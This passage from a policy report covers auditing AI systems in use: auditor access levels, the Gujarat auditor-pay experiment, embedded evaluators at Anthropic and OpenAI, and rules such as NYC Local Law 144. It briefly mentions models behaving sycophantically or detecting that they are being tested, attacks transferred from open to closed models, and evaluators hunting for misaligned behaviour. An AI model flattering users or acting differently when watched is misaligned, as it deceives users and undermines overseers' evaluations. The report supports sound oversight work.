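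A deployer can save much of this work by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If the output is a yes or a no, an expert has to check only the cases on which the versions disagree, because they are either both right or both wrong on the rest. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 1,000 cases, and the expert finds after ten hours of checking that the old version was right on 40 and the new one on 20. The new version therefore makes 20 more errors per 1,000 cases. The deployer still doesn't know the overall error rate of either version, or how well either handles the kinds of case that have appeared since it stored the set.

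This is harder with language models, because their answers nearly always differ in wording. Automatic scoring makes large tests practical, but the tests also have to be broad. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its instruction to keep answers short and saw no decline in the tests it ran. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set for each model whenever it changes the tool's standing instructions. A test would need about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a model's score from 80% to 77%.

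Deployers can't run such a test after every change, because providers don't announce every change. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little about the changes. A deployer can ask for a contract that requires notice of updates and lets it keep the old version for a few weeks while it compares the two. It can ask for these terms even where a regulator has approved that kind of update in advance.

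Keeping an old version also carries risks, because the deployer goes without the provider's repairs. A deployer should usually install an urgent security fix at once and test afterwards, but it can wait for test results before installing an update meant to make the system more pleasant to use.

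## Who carries out the audit and what access they need

A provider knows what it has changed in a model, and a deployer can find out what happened to its patients or job applicants, but each usually lacks the other's information. For example, only Anthropic could inspect the servers when a server error in August 2025 gave users worse answers. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

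The table shows what five kinds of auditor can usually see.

| Auditor | Operators | Field conditions | Test data | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Rarely | Only what the software records | Its own test sets, with few outcomes from use | Any it chooses, on its own data |
| Deployer | Yes | Yes | Its own cases and their outcomes, but not the training data | Those it can work out from outputs and outcomes |
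| Contractor | If the client is the deployer | If the client is the deployer | Whatever the client holds | Usually those in the contract |
| Regulator | If it can enter the premises | If it can enter the premises | If it can demand records from both sides | Can set them as well as check them |
| Outsider without permission | Rarely | Only in public places | Cases it collects itself | Those it can work out from outputs |

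*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual names for these arrangements. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or a firm working for the customer examines it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is a supposedly independent body engaged for the purpose. The last term is ambiguous because some people also apply it to audits by a consultant whom the provider chose and paid.

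Providers and deployers may also prefer not to look for problems in their own systems. Raji and colleagues cite the case of Google, which dismissed researchers and stopped them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later became central to its plans. They also argue that internal auditors tend to choose problems that are easy to measure, and that a company selling software to the police naturally thinks of the police before the people they stop.

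Regulators have less reason than companies to protect the product, but they often lack staff and expertise. The US Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks to assess medical AI, according to Raji and colleagues. NIST tested face recognition for years before it measured differences between demographic groups.

Outsiders can examine a system without anyone's approval, as the ACLU did when it tested Amazon's software on members of Congress and Austin's school district did when it filmed Waymo's cars. Studies of this kind by journalists and academics aren't usually called audits, although many have criteria, evidence and a published finding. But outsiders may not know where a system is in use. Ho and colleagues note that agencies refused requests from several civil-society groups, including the ACLU and POGO, for records of which face recognition technology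 the agencies used and why.

### Four levels of access

An auditor may have any of these kinds of access, alone or together:

- *Queries only.* The auditor chooses inputs and records the outputs.
- *Logs and real cases.* The auditor sees the inputs the system received in use, its outputs, what operators did with them and, where possible, what happened next.
- *Staff and premises.* The auditor can watch and interview operators, and measure things such as the light in the room or the speed of the network.
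- *Model internals.* The auditor can examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes while processing an input, and can train it further.

Full access of one kind doesn't give an auditor the other kinds. For example, an engineer with the complete weights of Google's eye-disease model would have learned nothing from them about upload times in the Thai clinics.

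Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access, which only lets auditors query a system, is not enough for a rigorous audit. They distinguish it from white-box access, which gives auditors full access to the system's internals, and outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

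An AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. If a fault appears on one input in a million, an auditor who sends 10,000 random queries has about a 1% chance of finding it. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs are relevant, and the result depends on their guesses. A provider who knows the queries can also correct the model's answers to those queries alone.

Queries also test the system only as a whole. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to 10% of harmful requests, and a separate filter blocks 95% of those answers. The auditor sees a rate of 0.5%. If a deployer later switches the filter off, the rate rises to 10%, which the auditor could not have predicted from the query results.

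An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which small change to an input would do the most to make the model fail, while an auditor who can only query the model has to search for it. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working them out on openly available models and then trying them on these closed ones. Training a model further can show whether a harmful ability remains after the developer has tried to remove it.

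Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor testing for sycophancy, in this case whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for signs of this in its conversations. Access to the internals also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't adjusting to users' politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations with no signs of sycophancy, but a weak classifier would also fail, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

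*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the trained model, because queries provide concrete evidence about the particular system. Queries work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This view is more favorable to query access than the previous one, but the two are compatible because the minimum can still be insufficient.

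Auditors of a system in use often learn more from records of real cases than from the model's weights. The researchers at Michigan used patients' records to show that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly, without access to the model's internals. Access to internals matters most for finding rare, hidden or deliberately triggered faults, which a sample of ordinary cases is unlikely to contain. It also matters when a model may detect that it is being tested.

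### Leaks and trade secrets

Providers object that deeper access could leak a model that was expensive to train, reveal methods to competitors, or let criminals remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection against these risks.

The technical one is an interface through which the auditor runs analyses on the provider's servers without being able to copy the weights. The auditor could also develop the tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them for the provider to run on the real one. Some results that seem harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

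To protect the provider's secrets, auditors can work in a secure room at its offices and be bound by confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, where the secrets are at least as dangerous as those of AI companies. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

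These measures do more to prevent theft than to help auditors publish their findings. An auditor who keeps every secret may be unable to show readers the evidence for a finding, as has already happened at Anthropic.

### Who pays the auditor

Good access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to report the wrong result. The best evidence on this comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

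Factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire an auditor to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure emissions and report to the factory and the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). For most factories this was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

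The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, gives the number under the new system as 233. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The factory had to use an auditor whom the experiment assigned to it at random.
- The auditor's flat fee came from a central pool and was high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
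- Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory as meeting the standard, many of them by a narrow margin unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' readings under the old system were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat measurements, and the new system closed between 50% and 70% of that gap. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

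The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories cut it most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The repeat visits may also have been a strong deterrent. If each false report has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who files ten has an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

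Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest is the same when an AI provider picks and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants more work has the same reason to find a system just good enough. Several other conditions differ:

- Gujarat had numerical limits for each pollutant, whereas experts disagree about what counts as sepsis, let alone a safe chatbot.
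- A second engineer could take the same reading within weeks, but the correct answer to an AI system's case may take years to emerge.
- The state had enough qualified auditors to assign at random. Few organisations can examine the internals of a leading language model.
- The regulator could fine or close a factory.

The method would therefore fit some AI audits better than others. A health regulator could collect a fee from every provider of brain-scan software, assign auditors at random and have a second group of radiologists re-read a fifth of the scans each auditor used. Re-reading stored scans should be easier than repeating a chimney reading, because the scans don't change. The method would fit less well for open-ended judgements, such as whether a model might deceive its developer, because two honest teams could reasonably disagree.

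### Assessors inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check that the company kept its safety commitments (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

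That update, dated 15 October, announced access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's earlier statement that its informal pilots should not count as audits of GPT-4 or Claude. METR has since expanded its work, and for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* it assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models.

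Dmytro Sizov reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) that six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is to analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot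 with OpenAI* describe the terms of their own agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
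| What the company may remove from a report | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may say about it | Whether the removal was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it affected the conclusions |
| Other terms on publication | Anthropic can't block a report | Findings from staff interviews need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

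Anthropic had more formal control before these terms, when its agreement with Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes let it veto publication of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It removed nothing from that review, which relied only on the company's internal version of its risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private data, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Better access can therefore make an assessor's judgement sounder but also harder for anyone else to check.

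A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". One remedy is to give the full text to a body that can keep it confidential. Transluce's unredacted findings, for example, will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, although a regulator would be more independent of OpenAI.

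Critics of OpenAI's programme complain mainly about its scope. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outsiders employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers thought the result fell far short. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), outside researchers feared that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

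Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether Transluce looked for a problem and found none, or lacked the access to look.

Gyges raises a different objection, that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority at any time. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. These rules reduce the financial conflict, but the companies still choose their assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did. Anthropic's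 *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that this work has no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Some of that money would be better spent on a central pool.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to test such claims, so an assessor is offering an expert opinion, and readers need to see the evidence to judge it. But some of this work does have a criterion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible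 that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which is close to an unfavourable audit finding.

Even the fullest access to a provider does not let auditors observe most of the settings where its models are used. METR's staff can study how Anthropic trains, tests and uses its models, but not how nurses or recruiters use them in another organisation.

### When an audit changes nothing

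An audit can make matters worse if people take it for approval and nobody acts on its findings. Raji and colleagues give two examples of companies using audits this way. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from a consultancy and controlled publication of the results, which led to conflicting accounts of them. Clearview AI advertised its face recognition as 100% accurate across all demographic groups according to the ACLU's method, but this claim did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs.

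Gujarat's old system shows how an audit can become a formality for everyone. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate for enforcement, so it barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing in part that the regulator didn't follow them up, but the court refused.

In reply, defenders of audits can point to results. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations with product recalls, redesigns, successful lawsuits and voluntary moratoriums on sales. The companies named in *Gender Shades* had cut their errors by the time of the repeat audit. These cases show that audits can work, but they are a poor guide to how often audits work, because people remember the ones that had an effect.

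The comparison in Gujarat is more informative because the factories faced the same regulator and penalties under both systems, but cut pollution only when the regulator could believe the reports. The pattern among the dirtiest factories suggests that credible reports would have achieved less without the penalties. Raji and colleagues reach a similar view from their survey of audits in finance, health and other fields. They identify five features that matter: how the target and scope are chosen, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access and legal protection, professional standards, and what has to happen after the audit. Nearly all the schemes they surveyed had specific standards, and all gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outside auditors of AI usually lack.

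An audit that lacks most of these features may still be worth doing, for example to find faults that a willing deployer will fix. But the deployer shouldn't present it to the public as assurance.

### What a finding should trigger

When the deployer sets the pass mark, it should also decide how it will respond to a bad result, depending on the fault.

*Correction* suits a fault with a known cause, such as a laboratory connection that sends the wrong units. It may not require changing the model. For example, Google's clinics had a specialist review rejected photographs, and an employer might need to give its recruiters more time per application. A correction remains unproven until a retest shows that it worked, as Waymo's recall demonstrated.

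Changing the threshold helps when a system ranks cases well but produces too many false alarms or misses. It doesn't fix poor ranking, such as that of Epic's first sepsis model before doctors had acted.

*Suspension* is right when the system does more harm than the alternative, so the auditor has to measure how the alternative performs. Suppose a hospital has agreed that radiologists using its software should miss no more than 5 bleeds in 100, and an audit finds that they miss 8. If they would miss 12 without the software, switching it off would add four missed bleeds per 100, so the hospital should keep it and add a second reader while looking for the cause. If they would miss 6 without it, the hospital should switch it off. Suspending the system only for one group of patients or during certain hours is often enough.

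Any finding that affects people's safety or rights should be published by default, because other deployers may be using the same version. The provider should have to tell those deployers at once. An auditor can reasonably delay the details of a security flaw until a fix is available, and must leave out anything that identifies a patient. A provider's embarrassment isn't a reason for delay, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

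Someone also needs the power to carry out these steps. A contractor can usually only report problems, and an outsider can only publish them. A deployer can switch off its own copy of the model but can't repair it. The provider can make repairs, but it may not know which hospitals have installed the new version. Each finding should therefore come with a named person responsible, a retest date and a consequence for missing that date, such as automatic suspension of the system for the group it was failing.

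## What current rules require and how far they are followed

New York City is one of the few places where the law requires audits on a fixed schedule. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent audit of certain hiring software every year. Other rules tend to require monitoring without setting a frequency, or apply mainly before a system goes on the market.

| Rules | Repetition | Operators | Field conditions | Test data | Metrics |
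|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitoring for life; new assessment after a substantial modification | Trained staff must oversee the system | Partly, through the rules on data | Must be relevant and sufficiently representative | Provider chooses and declares them |
| US medical devices with a change plan | Before each planned change | Not directly | Only if the plan includes them | Set out in the plan | Set out in the plan, with pass marks |
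| US federal agencies (M-25-21) | Periodic, no fixed interval | Training and oversight | Monitoring must detect changes in context | Agency assesses data quality | Agency chooses |
| Australian government standard | Periodic, no fixed interval | Yes, including by watching them work | Infrastructure and inputs | Partly, including a check for missing groups | Agency defines them in advance |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Continuous monitoring by the manufacturer | The car checks that the driver is available | Track and road tests | Set traffic scenarios | Partly set by the regulation |
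| New York City Local Law 144 | Every year | No | No | Past applicants, or a substitute | Impact ratio, with no pass mark |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and policing. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the system's intended setting. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life but does not define that level. The provider must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions.

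Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. They must also monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so whether a hospital has to test software on its own patients may depend on what those instructions say.

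A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Monthly retraining doesn't count if the provider described it in the original assessment. Changes outside the system don't count either. If a hospital's patients became much older, for example, no one would have modified the software, and only monitoring would show the effect.

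According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must monitor the system throughout its lifetime by actively collecting and analysing data on its performance, in proportion to the risks, and must use the data to check that the system still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, so the provider of a police system may never learn what happened after the system issued an alert.

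The EU's duties for high-risk AI have no compliance record yet because the EU postponed them. The Council adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026. It took effect on 27 July with a grace period for the monitoring duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*. The duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most systems on sale before those dates will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

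The amendment also loosened the monitoring duty. The original Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The Commission must now issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. If it waits until then, providers of hiring software will have three months to use the guidance before their duties begin. A template that suits both a CV ranker and a border camera would be hard to write, which is a reason for flexibility. But without a binding template, providers of similar software can measure different things, which will make it hard for a regulator to compare them.

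### Devices, government agencies and cars

American law on medical software is narrower. A device maker can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, the method for making and testing it, and its likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects bleeds might propose to retrain it on scans from new machines, provided that sensitivity stays above 88% and the false positive rate below 6% on a reserved set of scans. If a retrained version passes, the maker can release it without a new application.

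This forces the maker to choose the data and the pass marks before seeing the results. But the maker has to test only when it decides to change the software, so software that nobody updates may go untested while its performance declines. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, but they have no general duty to remeasure accuracy at set intervals. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, but the request created no new duties. The questions covered metrics, sources of data, what should trigger a response, and how people interact with the software.

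For US federal agencies, the main document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, train the staff who work with them and provide human oversight. Once a system is in use, they must monitor for changes in the system, its data or the context of use. M-25-21 calls for periodic review but doesn't set an interval, whereas an earlier memorandum required a human review at least once a year.

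Agencies had a year to document these practices. After that, they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that fell short, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. Agencies decide for themselves whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, so a count of compliant systems would include only those that agencies had classified as high-impact. New York's law has the same weakness.

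Australia's technical standard for government AI comes closest to covering all four points. Under *Statement 38*, agencies must test periodically after deployment, measure drift against metrics they defined beforehand, and make sure operators understand when, why and how to intervene. They must also monitor how well people and the system work together. The standard suggests that interviews and live observation, both of which Beede and colleagues used in the Thai clinics, may reveal more than surveys. It also tells agencies to check whether some groups aren't using the system at all, which an accuracy figure would not show. The standard calls for monitoring because changes in the operating environment and in inputs could degrade a system and cause harm (*Monitor*).

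Statement 38 sets no interval and no pass mark. An agency that tested every five years could say that it tested periodically.

Cars have more specific rules. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Before approval, the authorities examine the manufacturer's safety management and see the system tested on tracks and real roads. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must monitor safety incidents, correct the faults it finds and report critical incidents to the authorities. UN guidelines for more advanced automated vehicles also include monitoring and reporting while the vehicles are in use.

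The United States does not apply these UN regulations, so they would not have bound Waymo in Austin. Even if they had, the manufacturer's monitoring might have missed the illegal passes, since the evidence came from the school district's cameras.

### New York City's yearly audit

Local Law 144 deserves more attention than the other rules because it has been in force long enough for people to check its effects. It covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the software each year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants that they use the software. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

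The law applies only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software. One weights its score at 40% and the CV and interview at 30% each. The other weights the score at 30% and the CV and interview at 35% each. Only the first needs an audit, although the software may treat applicants identically at both.

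The auditor's main result is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the men and 32 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. With one fewer woman advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78. Because there are so few applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.10, so the auditor can't tell a serious difference from none.

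Local Law 144 does not require a minimum ratio, such as 0.8. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met its duty under this law, although it might face a claim under other laws against discrimination.

### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not depend on whether applicants were actually suitable for the job. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, and the audit would not show that it was useless for finding good workers. The ratio also cannot distinguish software that rejects suitable women from software that rejects unsuitable ones.

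The audits also leave out operators. If the software advances equal shares of men and women and a recruiter then rejects half the women, every ratio in the audit is still 1. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Auditing the Audits* that auditors study hiring tools as part of the full hiring process, including how the tools interact with one another and with the people who make decisions.

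For software that produces scores, the prescribed metric is often the wrong one. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the sample median, but employers set their own thresholds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report differences across the whole range of scores.

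The law's list of groups also omits age, disability and pregnancy, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Yearly audits therefore often have no ratios for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, and may never have them unless someone combines several years of data. A ratio for ten people would be of little use to an employer, since one more selection could move it from 0.8 to 1.

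### The data in the audits

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of people the software had assessed. This is a good feature of the law, since such records come from real use. However, auditors may pool records from several employers. Suppose one employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. If the auditor adds records from other employers, where the software selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.96. All the employers could post that figure, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. *From Transparency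 to Accountability and Back* notes that the law also allows an employer to leave out particular periods if it discloses the omission.

Another 16% of reports used "test data", which the rules define only as data that is not historical. An auditor may use it when there are too few real records. In one case, the auditor created fake scores with a random number function, so the ratios calculated from them don't measure how the software treats applicants.

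Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the software had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If the software selected *a* of a group's *n* known members, and *x* other applicants did not give the information, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

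*a*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*a* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Suppose the software advances 36 of 80 women (45%) and half of the men, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 36/120, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it advanced them all instead, the ratio would be 1.27. In the audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

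Gerchick and colleagues accept that the calculation is a worst case, because the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. The law requires employers to report only how many such applicants there were, but employers could narrow the range by also reporting how many of them the software selected.

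Auditors also defined the ratio differently. A group's ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides the group's rate by the highest rate of any group, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the software, which would end the duty to repeat the audit. Some repeat audits seemed to use data from the same period as the year before, so they could not have detected any drift. New reports sometimes replaced old ones at the same web address, and few readers would have kept a copy. Without version numbers, it was also hard to tell whether a ratio had changed because of new software or new applicants.

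### How many employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The 95% of employers for which the study found no audit report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the law didn't apply because it gave the software's score too little weight. It might also have posted a report where nobody could find it, or carried out an audit and not published the results. Because outsiders can't tell these cases apart, researchers can measure how many employers comply but not how many fail to, a problem that *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance".

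Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, so the gap between the two figures does not measure non-compliance.

The published results are probably not typical of the software in use. In the first study, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Employers with worse results had a reason to keep them private, because a poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and no law promised them protection for publishing it. The maximum fine for a continuing violation is $547,500 a year, which may be less than the cost of losing a lawsuit. (The law does not say whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job posting, so the actual cost is unclear.)

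Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This sounds much worse than the previous result because it counts audits rather than individual ratios, but the two are compatible. If an audit contains 15 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 46% chance that at least one will.

### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found this enforcement "ineffective".

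The auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants are also unlikely to know that software rejected them, or that the employer should have had it audited. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

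The Comptroller's staff then repeated part of the department's work. The department had found one problem among 32 companies that had published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department may well have missed problems because it had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had made an effort to comply by publishing audits, so they provide no evidence about companies that had posted nothing.

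The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers carry out their yearly audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt's account appears on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The firm benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but the account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

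The two studies of the law also disagree on whether it lets the department investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* says it does not, while the Comptroller concluded that it does and that the department rarely used this power. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have done much more without a new law.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Much of the department's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, so it is too early to say whether hiring audits will get the same attention. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

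### Detailed duties or sector practice

Both sides can cite New York's experience in the wider dispute over whether the law should specify how to audit AI systems or leave the method to each sector.

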